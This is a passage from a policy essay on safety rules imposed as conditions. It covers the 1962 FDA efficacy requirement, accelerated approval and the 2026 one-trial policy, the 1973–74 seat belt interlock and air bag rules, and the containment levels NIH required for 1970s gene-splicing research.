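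Another economist, Martin Baily, tried to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of running out of easy discoveries. His estimates imply that regulation alone made it 3.8 times as expensive to develop a given number of drugs. But when Grabowski and colleagues ran his equation again with five more years of data, Baily's measure of how far easy discoveries had run out no longer had a detectable effect. Easy discoveries may still have run out, but the result shows that his measure was unreliable, which also makes his estimate for regulation hard to trust.

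Grabowski and colleagues preferred to compare the United States with Britain. British companies did similar research, so a shortage of ideas or a fear of another thalidomide should have affected them too. The fear was perhaps stronger in Britain, where thalidomide had directly harmed people. But Britain regulated more lightly. It did not review the safety of new drugs before sale until 1963, or require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. If American research became less productive than British research between those dates, the 1962 law was a likely cause.

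They measured how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced, relative to its research spending. They left out drugs discovered elsewhere because American companies sold many of their products in Britain, so an American slowdown would also have reduced the British total. They assumed that regulation did not contribute to any fall in British productivity before 1971, which was deliberately generous to the American law. British rules were becoming stricter too, and British companies also designed drugs for the American market, so regulation probably caused some of the British decline. Their estimate of the American law's effect is therefore too low, if anything.

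One study found no statistically significant drop in British research productivity when safety reviews began in 1963, in sharp contrast to the United States after 1962. This would fit the idea that the expensive requirements were proof of effectiveness and control over testing. However, the estimated British effect was negative, and the test covered only the eleven years from 1960 to 1970, so it could easily have missed a real drop.

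The law probably caused a large part of the fall in new drugs, but Peltzman's method did not justify his claim that it caused all of it. The comparison with Britain is the better design. However, both studies count new drugs, which treats a cure and a slightly different tranquilliser as equal, so neither can show how many patients suffered from the decline.

Critics of the FDA also complained of a "drug lag", in which Americans waited for medicines that patients abroad could already get. Before 1962, American companies usually introduced their discoveries at home first. Afterwards, a steadily growing percentage of the American discoveries that reached Britain went on sale there first, or never went on sale in the United States. This hurt patients with serious diseases and no good treatment the most. But patients in the first country to sell a drug were also the first exposed to any undiscovered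 side effects, as thalidomide had shown.

### What the proof was worth

The clearest benefit of drug approval is the thalidomide harm it prevented among American children, which was due to the 1938 law. The case for the 1962 amendments rests mostly on the useless or dangerous drugs that they kept from patients. Nobody can count those drugs reliably, because many never reached an application. Companies dropped them after a bad trial or did not try to develop them.

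Without the review of older drugs, a medicine from 1955 that patients were already taking could have stayed on sale indefinitely without anyone checking that it worked, while a newer and better rival had to go through expensive trials. Huber complained that American law tends to treat old and new hazards this unequally. Congress avoided some of that inequality by applying the new condition to everything the FDA had approved since 1938, and the review led to many older products being taken off the market. Patients who had been taking an ineffective drug could then switch to one that worked, and those who had been paying for it could stop. Peltzman's shortfall leaves out this benefit because it counts only new drugs.

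Since 1992 the FDA has let many drugs onto the market before the proof was complete, and researchers have followed what happened to them. This gives us a more direct way to judge the value of proof.

### Approval first, proof later

Patient groups had asked for more flexibility, and the FDA responded in 1992 with *accelerated approval* for drugs against serious diseases. It lets a company sell a drug on the evidence of a surrogate endpoint, a measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients do benefit. In effect, the FDA waives part of the condition in return for a promise to meet it later. As with the invented ferries, the question is whether companies finish the work once they are earning money.

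Confirmatory trials were often slow. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of the uses to which the FDA gave accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 did not have completed confirmatory trials. Some of those approvals were recent, so not every missing trial was late. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) has a longer follow-up for cancer drugs, which make up most of the programme. Of the 166 cancer drug uses given accelerated approval from 1992 through 2022, 102 had full approval by the end of August 2024, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were unresolved.

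So among the cases with an outcome, nearly a quarter ended in withdrawal. The FDA had found these drugs promising enough to let patients take them, which suggests that the ordinary demand for full proof keeps out a fair number of drugs that would otherwise reach patients. Some of the withdrawn drugs may have worked, though. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025), a second study with a slightly different count, gives the reasons for 31 withdrawals. Twelve drugs had shown no benefit for the use in question, ten raised concerns about safety or effectiveness, and for the other nine the confirmatory data never came.

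Full approval is also weaker evidence of benefit to patients than it sounds. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials that led to full approval showed that patients lived longer. Others may have shown that patients had a better quality of life, or a delay in the disease's progress that they valued. But Naci and colleagues note that the confirmatory trials for more than half of accelerated approvals again relied on a surrogate measure.

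They also made the most direct attempt to compare the costs and benefits of letting patients have the drugs early. They estimated how many people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, took cancer drugs with accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, before the FDA had confirmed or withdrawn them. They then used survival figures from the trials to model how much longer those patients lived than they would have on the usual treatment, and how much more Medicare spent.

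About 179,000 patients received the drugs, which added 76,164 years of life at a cost of $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 for each year gained. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68 percent of those years. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug for a use in which it prolonged life, and 17 percent received one for a use that later lost its approval. The cost per year gained ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

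These are rough figures. Medicare does not publish which disease each patient took a drug for, so Naci and colleagues inferred it from the records of one large private insurer. When a prescription could have been for more than one disease, they assigned it to the use with a proven survival benefit. This makes early access look better, but they also left out improvements in quality of life, which has the opposite effect. Even so, 76,000 years of life is a serious loss to weigh against any rule that would have made all these patients wait, and nobody knew in advance which three approvals would provide most of those years.

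In December 2022, Congress passed a law meant to preserve early access to drugs while getting proof sooner. It lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. Fairly good evidence supports this requirement. Tibau and colleagues found that, among cancer uses that won full approval, the median time to full approval was 2.8 years when the trial had begun by the time of accelerated approval and 5.6 years when it had not. In their second study, bad drugs also left the market sooner when a trial was under way, with a median time to withdrawal of 3.8 years, compared with 7.3 years without one.

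Part of that difference may come from the drugs themselves. Companies have more reason to start a trial early if they expect good results, and Tibau and colleagues found that the drugs with the largest benefits also completed their trials soonest. Forcing a reluctant company to start early may therefore save less than three years. But a company will find it much harder to put off a trial indefinitely once patients have enrolled. Recruitment may also become difficult after patients can get the drug without joining a trial.

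### One trial or two

For decades the FDA usually expected two successful pivotal trials for an ordinary drug. Since 1997, Congress had allowed it to accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence", such as results in a related disease or laboratory evidence of how the drug works. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, published in February, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced that one good trial with confirmatory evidence would now be enough by default. Makary was the FDA commissioner and Prasad ran the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products.

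The change was smaller than it sounded. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) examined every novel drug approved from 2016 through 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals were most often based on one study. *One and Done*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that a company that wanted to run one trial used to have to explain why two were unnecessary or impossible. Under the 2026 change, the FDA would instead have to explain why it wanted a second.

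The case for requiring two trials is that a useless drug can appear to work by chance. Under the usual statistical threshold, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work in any one trial. If the trials are independent, its chance of appearing to work in both of two trials is 2.5 percent of 2.5 percent, or about 0.06 percent. Prasad and Makary give the same figures.

How many bad approvals this means depends on how many useless drugs companies test. Suppose that 1,000 drugs enter pivotal trials, and that a drug that really works has a 90 percent chance of succeeding in each one. Leave aside the confirmatory evidence, and assume that the FDA approves every drug that passes:

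| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 of 1,000 | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 of 1,000 | Two | 405 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 50 of 1,000 | One | 45 | 23.8 | 35% |
| 50 of 1,000 | Two | 40.5 | 0.6 | 1.4% |

If half of the candidate drugs work, dropping the second trial adds about 12 useless drugs and 45 effective ones, which many patients would consider a good trade. If only one in twenty works, dropping the trial adds 23 useless drugs and fewer than five effective ones, and over a third of all approved drugs are useless.

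Prasad and Makary's main argument is, in effect, that the upper half of the table describes modern medicine. They write that two trials made sense when companies tested substances without knowing much about how the substances acted. Now researchers can often show that a drug reaches its target and changes the body in the expected way before the large trial begins. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts and that later had a visible effect on national death rates.

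Imatinib is a convenient example because a drug that effective would pass almost any test. The number of trials matters more for a drug with a modest effect in a disease that scientists only partly understand. Prasad and Makary allow for this to some extent, saying that the FDA may still ask for two trials if a drug's mechanism is unclear or if the trial measured only a surrogate or short-term outcome.

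They also argue that a second trial is poor protection if both trials are badly designed, for example if they compare the drug with a treatment that doctors no longer use. They are right, and the table exaggerates the value of the second trial to the extent that the two share a flaw. But a company could run two well-designed trials, so this is an argument for better trials rather than fewer. Their practical point is stronger. A pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years, and reviewers could examine a single trial more closely.

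A single trial, if it is large enough, can also be as demanding as two, because the FDA can set a threshold so strict that a useless drug would pass it as rarely as it would pass two ordinary trials. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, that many of the big heart disease trials he had worked on essentially met this standard. He pointed out that more than half of approvals already relied on one trial with supporting evidence. He considered the factors in the journal article on the policy reasonable, but worried that the article was too short to include all the details such a policy needs.

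Other critics objected more strongly to how the FDA had made the decision. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked whether the two authors had consulted anyone, and said the agency would normally publish a draft guide with such an announcement. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer centre for many years, gave the policy and its handling as one of his reasons for leaving the agency. An anonymous industry expert doubted that the change would lower drug prices, and said the FDA should reverse it if safety problems increased over the next five years or so.

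### The one-trial policy since February

Both authors, Makary and Prasad, left their posts before they could carry out the one-trial policy. Makary resigned on May 12, 2026, according to Drug Topics' *Makary Resigns as FDA Commissioner After 13 Months Via Screenshot* (2026). Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had run the FDA's food division, became acting commissioner. The health department said that Makary's other reforms would "continue to move forward", but BioSpace's *Makary's reforms will live on at FDA even as leadership turns over* reported that it was unclear whether these included the one-trial policy.

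The FDA answered that question on June 24 in the draft guide for companies. The guide supports approval based on one trial, but more cautiously than the February article. The FDA generally expects either a highly persuasive trial or strong confirmatory evidence, preferably from controlled trials of the same drug in a related disease or of similar drugs. A highly persuasive trial would normally measure something like death or irreversible harm, include a broad range of patients and lose track of very few of them. The agency also concedes the point in the lower half of the table, warning that when there is little prior reason to think a drug works, one trial at the usual threshold may let through too many false positives and a stricter threshold may be necessary.

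In July Diamantas backed away from some of the policies that Makary had announced in journals, as RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reported. By then the one-trial policy had also been set out in a formal draft, so it depended less on the February article. The comment period ended on September 22. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a trade column from December 3, still describes the document as a draft, so it is not yet binding.

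Companies that sell worldwide may run two trials anyway. European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001, but only when the results are exceptionally compelling. In September, the leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". Relying on one trial is also risky for the company, because if spoiled supplies or poor record-keeping ruin it, there is no second set of data.

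Meanwhile, on October 14, the FDA announced a plan for more flexible reviews of drugs for rare diseases (Jensen, 2026, *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). The law still requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, as it has since 1962, but the FDA decides how much evidence is substantial. The agency moved from two trials to one without asking Congress, and a later commissioner could reverse the change in the same way.

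## Seat belt interlocks and air bags

Unlike drug companies, American carmakers can sell a new product without government approval. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the Department of Transportation sets safety standards through its National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Each standard becomes mandatory on a set date, and carmakers certify that their own cars meet it. NHTSA can later test the cars and order a recall, but people are already driving them by then.

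In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, White (1983) explained for the Supreme Court that vehicle safety standards must be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. Objective terms are very important when companies certify their own cars, because they cannot honestly certify a car against a test that gives a different result each time. Tests using the crash-test dummies of 1971 gave inconsistent results. In 1972 the Sixth Circuit accepted that NHTSA could demand technology that did not exist yet, but required the agency to find a better dummy before enforcing its air bag rule.

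### A deadline that kept moving

The first version of that rule, Standard 208, dates from 1967 and required only that cars have seat belts. Few people wore them. In one roadside study of cars from 1968 to 1971, 16 percent of drivers in large metropolitan areas and 9 percent in small cities had a lap belt on.

In 1969 the department therefore proposed *passive restraints*, meaning protection that works without any action by the occupant. There were two main kinds. An air bag inflates from the steering column or dashboard when a sensor detects a crash. An automatic belt stays attached to the car and wraps around the occupant without any buckling. White counted about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject by 1983. These were the main changes to the deadline for front seats:

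| Decision | Deadline for passive restraints |
| --- | --- |
| First proposal, 1969 | January 1972 |
| NHTSA, March 1971 | August 1973 |
| NHTSA, October 1971 | August 1975 |
| NHTSA, 1975 | August 1976 |
| Secretary Coleman, December 1976 | None |
| Secretary Adams, 1977 | 1982 models for large cars, 1984 models for all |
| NHTSA under Secretary Lewis, 1981 | A one-year delay for large cars, then none |
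| Secretary Dole, 1984 | 10 percent of 1987 models, rising to all cars built after September 1, 1989 |

*Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005) traces the delay of October 1971 to a White House meeting on April 27, 1971, at which Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained to President Nixon about the cost of regulation. Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman later testified that the president told him to have the air bag rules stopped. John Volpe, the transportation secretary, objected in writing but was unsuccessful. After negotiating with the carmakers, the department postponed the passive restraint requirement for two years. In the meantime, carmakers could fit seat belts with an ignition interlock, a device that keeps the engine from starting until the people in front have buckled up.

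Albaum had been an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for air bags, but this part of his account rests on White House memos, a tape and sworn testimony. He found no direct evidence that Nixon's staff suggested the interlock. Ford had promoted the idea hardest, and Peugeot, Renault and others had brought it to NHTSA the year before. The interlock requirement probably came out of the negotiations, as something the department could ask for in return for the delay. The episode supports Gerard and Lave's argument about waivers, since the carmakers needed only the president's help to get their delay.

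### Sit, buckle, start

From August 15, 1973, a carmaker that did not install passive restraints had to install the interlock. The driver had to sit down, fasten the belt and turn the key, in that order. A sensor detected whether someone was in the seat, and a logic circuit checked whether that person had then latched the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. If not, the starter motor would not run. A warning also sounded if someone unbuckled during the trip.

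The order mattered because cars from 1972 and 1973 had only a buzzer and a light, which drivers had learned to silence by knotting the belt or leaving it fastened behind them. The 1974 cars also had a new belt, whose shoulder strap was permanently joined to the lap strap. In earlier cars, drivers could wear the lap belt and leave the shoulder belt on its hook, and most of those who buckled up did.

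NHTSA formally adopted the interlock option in February 1972 without citing any research on whether it would work. Albaum's claim that none existed is slightly too strong, because *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems* (Cohen and Brown, 1973) lists a February 1971 NHTSA test in which government employees driving government cars with interlocks used the belts 95 percent of the time. But the test was a poor guide to what owners would do, since employees are unlikely to tamper with the wiring in an official car.

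Cohen and Brown's NHTSA-funded study began about six months after the agency made its decision. They fitted rental cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina, with four systems in turn, using up to 83 cars at a time. A counter in the boot recorded how often the driver started the engine and how often someone pulled out the belt.

| System in the rental car | Drivers interviewed | Trips with belt use |
| --- | --- | --- |
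| Belts with no reminder | 152 | 23% |
| Belts with the 1972 buzzer and light | 300 | 51% |
| Joined belt, with a reminder that was harder to fool | 287 | 49% |
| The same belt and reminder, with the interlock | 94 | 56% |

The differences among the last three systems were not statistically significant. On this evidence, the interlock worked little better than a buzzer, although the interlock phase ran over Christmas and included few drivers. The interlock may have had more effect on shoulder belt use. Of the drivers with an interlock, 80 percent said they wore the shoulder belt on more than half their trips, compared with 65 percent of those with the joined belt and a reminder, and under 10 percent of those with the older belts.

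The buzzer's results should have raised doubts about using rental cars to predict belt use in drivers' own cars. In drivers' own cars, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found belt use of 18 percent with the buzzer and 16 percent without it. People who rent a car for two days have little reason to disable a buzzer or interlock. When Cohen and Brown asked the drivers about their own cars, nearly a third said they would disconnect the system, and another 19 percent of those with the interlock said they would modify it.

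The study came out in April 1973, four months before the deadline. By then General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat had asked NHTSA to drop the interlock because they doubted its reliability, and a national advisory committee on vehicle safety also opposed it. NHTSA replied that these worries were speculative and that the makers were responsible for quality control.

### What drivers did with it

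At first the interlock worked better than the rental cars had suggested. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes two large field studies. In the first, observers at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas found that 59 percent of drivers in 1974 cars wore a belt, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars. The second study, in 19 cities, found rates of about 67 and 28 percent.

The effect then wore off. Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, followed belt use month by month in a 19-city survey for NHTSA. In February 1974, 64 percent of the people in the front seats of 1974 cars wore both belts. By November it was 41 percent. Use of both belts in 1973 cars stayed between 3 and 6 percent throughout. At the end of 1974 the interlock cars were still well ahead:

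| Front-seat occupants, November and December 1974 | 1974 cars (interlock) | 1973 cars (buzzer) | Cars from before 1972 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both belts | 41% | 5% | 5% |
| Lap belt only | 10% | 23% | 11% |
| No belt | 49% | 72% | 84% |

Disabled or bypassed interlocks accounted for most of the decline, according to telephone interviews. A third of drivers said that someone had disabled the interlock in their car, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13 percent got around it, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs. The total of 46 percent was close to the half of drivers in Cohen and Brown's study who had said they would do something of the kind, so NHTSA had a fairly accurate forecast of the tampering before the interlock went on sale.

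Nineteen percent of drivers also reported that the interlock had malfunctioned, most often by preventing the car from starting even after they had buckled up. About half of these drivers were still driving with the fault. Among all the drivers, 59 percent had an unfavourable impression of the system and 36 percent had a favourable one.

Part of the gain probably came from the joined belt, since every 1974 car with an interlock had one and nobody could buckle it without the shoulder strap. Still, the gain was valuable. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, lap and shoulder belts reduce the risk of death in the front seats by 45 percent, and air bags reduce it by 11 percent. If new belt wearers are as likely to crash as everyone else, raising the use of both belts by 25 percentage points saves about as many lives as giving everyone an air bag. Even at the end of 1974, the use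 of both belts was 36 percentage points higher in the interlock cars than in the 1973 cars. It is unclear how long that lead would have lasted, since owners were still learning how to disable the device.

### The ban

NHTSA had received over 400 letters about the interlock by October 19, 1973, and estimated that more than 98 percent of them opposed it. Newspapers ran stories about stranded motorists, and dealers said the device was costing them sales.

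On August 12, 1974, Representative Louis Wyman of New Hampshire proposed an amendment to forbid NHTSA from requiring interlocks. Members of the House told stories of cars that would not start and argued about individual liberty, then passed the amendment by 339 votes to 49. John Moss of California led the opposition but made little effort to save the interlock, which he told the House had come out of the Nixon meeting. He concentrated on protecting the passive restraint rule. A month later the Senate voted 64 to 21 for a similar ban. President Gerald Ford signed the final bill on October 28, 1974, just over fourteen months after the interlock requirement took effect.

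The law barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or a continuous buzzer, or from accepting either as a way to meet a standard. It also let Congress veto any future standard that required something other than seat belts. Later that year Congress ended the grants it had offered to states that made people wear belts.

In place of the interlock, NHTSA required a warning light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. A study of rental cars at the Phoenix airport soon found that 13.1 percent of drivers with the new warning wore both belts, compared with 12.8 percent of drivers with no warning.

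A four-second sound is still the legal minimum, but NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (January 2025) will require a sound that continues for as long as someone in front is unbelted and the car is moving faster than about six miles an hour. It also adds warnings for the back seats. The vast majority of new cars already had front-seat alerts lasting at least 90 seconds, so drivers now put up with something close to what Congress banned. NHTSA expected the rule to save about 50 lives a year once fully in effect.

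The deadlines were September 2026 for front seats and September 2027 for rear seats. Carmakers asked for more time, and in April 2026 NHTSA's second rule under that title (2026) moved both deadlines to September 2028. The agency could not estimate the costs or benefits of the delay but concluded that it would be good for society overall. The Transportation Research Board had noted in 2004 that NHTSA and the industry were still wary of devices that drivers might find intrusive. The same worry also affects the unfinished rule on drunk-driving detection.

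### Withdrawal and State Farm

After the interlock, officials worried about how the public would react to passive restraints. In December 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, found passive restraints technically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement for them because he expected widespread resistance. He proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. General Motors had already sold air bags as an option on its 1974 to 1976 models. In 1973 it had talked of making a million cars with air bags for 1975, but it installed them in at most about 10,000 and then stopped, citing a lack of interest from buyers.

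Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial and set new deadlines. In February 1981, Secretary Andrew Lewis reopened the rulemaking because the car industry was in financial trouble, and NHTSA withdrew the requirement later that year.

NHTSA gave a different reason for the withdrawal. In 1977 it had expected 60 percent of new cars to have air bags and the rest automatic belts. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars. Most of those belts could easily be detached and left that way, and owners who did so would probably not wear them. NHTSA said it could not count on even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use from a rule that would cost about $1 billion. Standard 208 set a level of performance and let carmakers choose how to meet it, and nearly all of them had chosen the method that owners could most easily defeat.

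Insurance companies led by State Farm challenged the withdrawal, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in June 1983. Justice White wrote that NHTSA had to justify withdrawing a safety standard just as it would issuing one, by examining the evidence and showing a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The Court found that NHTSA had failed to do this in two ways.

First, if detachable belts were useless, NHTSA could have stopped accepting them and required air bags, which it still considered effective. NHTSA did not mention that option in its explanation. All nine justices agreed on this point.

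Second, NHTSA had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. An automatic belt keeps working until its owner unhooks it, so it protects people who would forget to fasten an ordinary one. NHTSA had also rejected belts that could not be detached by treating them like the interlock, although these belts did not stop the car from starting.

The vote on detachable belts was five to four. Surveys had found belt use more than twice as high in cars with automatic belts, but those cars also had interlocks, and their owners had chosen to buy them. Justice Rehnquist and three others thought NHTSA could reasonably decide that the surveys were weak evidence about belt use in cars in general. I find their view of the surveys persuasive, but it was not enough to uphold the withdrawal, because they also thought NHTSA should have considered air bags.

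The ruling sent the question back to NHTSA without restoring the deadline or requiring air bags. The department suspended the requirement for another year while it considered what to do (Federal Register, 1984). An administration could still abandon the standard, but it would have to give reasons a court would accept.

### The bargain with the states

In July 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole reinstated the passive restraint requirement, which carmakers would phase in starting with the 1987 models. The department could drop the requirement if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts.

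This gave the carmakers a strong reason to want belt laws. They set up an organisation called Traffic Safety Now and lobbied state legislatures on a large scale. Belt laws did not reach the threshold in time, so the requirement stayed, but by 1992 they covered 93 percent of the population. In 1983, 14 percent of drivers wore belts. About 60 percent of people did by the early 1990s, and 84 percent by 2009.

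The laws may have been the more valuable half of the bargain, because belts offer much more protection than air bags. American officials had known about this option for years. The Australian state of Victoria made wearing belts compulsory in 1971, and use in its metropolitan areas rose to 75 percent, higher than the interlock achieved in the American field studies. Deaths of car occupants there fell by 24 percent in the first nine months compared with a year earlier.

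Most carmakers first met Dole's rule with automatic belts. In the most popular kind, a motor pulled a shoulder strap into place along the roof rail, but the occupant had to fasten the lap belt by hand. Someone who forgot the lap belt could slide under the shoulder strap in a crash. The belts were also cumbersome and unreliable, and carmakers began to switch to air bags. NHTSA encouraged the switch by letting a car with a driver's air bag go without automatic protection on the passenger side until September 1993. Chrysler made driver air bags standard in all its 1990 cars.

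By then air bags helped to sell cars, because buyers thought them safer than automatic belts. In 1991 Congress required air bags for the driver and front passenger in all cars built after September 1, 1997, and in light trucks a year later. The statute probably sped up the adoption of passenger bags more than that of driver bags, which were already spreading. Albaum points out that air bags also spread in Europe, Canada and Australia because customers there wanted them, but he attributes that demand to the good results in the United States. The American rule may therefore have mattered most because it put enough air bags on the road for people to see that they worked.

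### Children in front of air bags

The dangers of air bags were also becoming clear. To pass the test in Standard 208, an air bag had to protect an unbelted, average-sized man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a barrier. An unbelted man flies forward, so the bag needed a powerful inflator to fill before he reached the dashboard. The force of the opening bag could kill anyone very close to it, even in a minor crash.

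The people most at risk were babies in rear-facing seats, unbelted children thrown forward by hard braking, and short drivers who sat close to the wheel. The test reflected the original reason for passive restraints, which was that Americans did not wear belts. By 1994, 68 percent did, but carmakers still had to build bags strong enough for those who did not.

Carmakers had raised the problem early. In June 1971 Ford ran advertisements warning about "out-of-position" occupants, and NHTSA replied that solutions existed. General Motors asked for more time that year because of tests on baboons sitting out of position. A 1972 report for the White House science office, which was otherwise critical of air bags, said the danger to out-of-position children seemed solved or nearly solved. The carmakers had an interest in finding faults with air bags, which may have made their warning easier to dismiss.

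NHTSA confirmed the first death from an air bag in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. By November 1996, it estimated that air bags had saved 1,664 people, and its investigators had identified 51 people killed by them. Driver bags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19. The ratio was much worse for passenger bags, which had killed about one person for every five they saved (32 killed, including 31 children, and 164 saved).

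NHTSA warned parents, required new labels and let some owners install a switch to turn the air bag off. In March 1997 it also began letting carmakers certify their air bags with a sled test, which imitates a crash without driving the car into a barrier. This allowed them to use weaker inflators. Peak pressure in the redesigned bags was 13 to 16 percent lower, and the pressure rose 24 to 30 percent more slowly.

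A rule issued in 2000 required makers to design air bags that were less dangerous to small adults and young children. It took effect beginning with the 2003 models, and all light vehicles had to comply by September 2007. These "advanced" air bags can use sensors to inflate less forcefully, or not at all, when a child is in the seat.

At the same time, a national campaign urged parents to put children in the back seat. Between 1995 and 2001, the share of children up to age three who rode in front fell from 26 to 8 percent in crash records from three states, and air bag deaths in that age group fell by about two-thirds. Among children aged 8 to 12, the share in front fell only from 39 to 35 percent, and deaths declined only slightly. Weaker bags should have helped both groups, so the difference suggests that much of the decline in deaths in those years came from moving children to the back.

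In 2008 NHTSA confirmed one air bag death. NHTSA's *Counts for Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* put the total at 296 by the start of 2009, made up of 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. The agency also estimated that air bags had saved 27,022 people by July 2008.

### What the delay cost

Air bags have saved far fewer people than NHTSA once predicted. In 1977 it expected passive restraints to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and in 1980 it expected 9,000. Air bags took more than twenty years to save as many people as NHTSA's 1977 estimate implied for a little over two years. Part of the gap arose because old cars stayed on the road and more people wore belts. But air bags alone could never have come close to the 1977 estimate. A device that prevents 11 percent of deaths would save 12,000 people a year only if more than 100,000 a year would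 die without it, and American road deaths in 1982 came to 46,300.

Even so, the thirteen-year delay between the 1976 deadline and the one that finally held probably led to thousands of deaths. If half of the people who died in crashes in 1982 were in the front seats of cars, air bags in every car would have saved about 2,500 of them. But even with a mid-1970s deadline, air bags would have taken years to reach most of the cars on the road.

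Introducing air bags earlier would also have killed more children, at least until someone recognised the danger. Few people wore seat belts in the 1970s, and NHTSA did not begin its campaign to move children to the back seat until the 1990s.

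## Weakened bacteria as a condition for gene-splicing experiments

In the mid-1970s, American biologists who wanted to put mammalian genes into bacteria had to wait until someone had bred a weakened strain and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had certified it. Unlike the air bag rule, this requirement had no deadline, so the wait would last as long as it took to produce the strain.

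*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental impact statement, describes a typical experiment:

1. Enzymes cut the DNA of one organism, such as a rat, into fragments.
2. Enzymes also cut open a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its chromosome.
3. The researchers mix the two, and some of the rat fragments join the plasmids.
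4. They put the plasmids into bacteria, which copy the rat DNA each time they divide.

Gene-splicing experiments usually used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to give it genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in mice. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* recounts that Robert Pollack and other colleagues objected because the altered bacteria might spread colon cancer if they escaped. Berg could not rule this out and dropped that part of the work.

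Ordinary animal DNA was a worry too, because a mixture of unknown fragments might include a dormant virus. An escape of the bacteria might also be impossible to undo. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer pointed out that bacteria, unlike DDT, would keep multiplying after people stopped making them.

### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer introduced a much simpler way of splicing genes that many more laboratories could soon use. The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the risks. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading. These included giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and inserting genes that might promote cancer. For other animal DNA, the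 committee asked only for great care.

The letter had no legal force, but the pause held. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote for a federal bioethics commission, reports no known violations.

In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. Most were molecular biologists, but 16 were journalists and four were lawyers. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk, and that the precautions should start strict and loosen as knowledge improved.

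Scientists at the Asilomar conference also backed a new precaution, the use of weakened bacteria. Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* credits the geneticist Roy Curtiss with proposing a mutant *E. coli* that would quickly self-destruct if it escaped, and Curtiss volunteered to build it. The draft *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that DNA from mammals and birds go only into "demonstrably safe" hosts, and predicted that special strains would be available "in the near future". On the day the meeting ended, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded research.

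### Matching containment to the experiment

On June 23, 1976, NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, issued formal guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar rules. They prohibited some experiments, such as cloning the gene for botulinum toxin or releasing altered organisms into the environment. All other experiments needed a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment, so that one could make up for a failure in the other.

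The physical levels ran from P1 to P4:

- P1 was ordinary good laboratory practice.
- P2 added limits on access and a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth.
- P3 required a separate laboratory with safety cabinets and lower air pressure than the rest of the building.
- P4 required airlocks, showers and sterilisation of all air and waste. Few such laboratories existed.

The biological levels took their names from *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain:

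- EK1 was ordinary K-12 with plasmids that do not easily pass from one bacterium to another.
- EK2 was a combination of bacterium and plasmid (or bacterial virus) that researchers had weakened genetically. Under conditions like those in nature, no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the foreign DNA going, either by surviving or by passing it to another bacterium.
- EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

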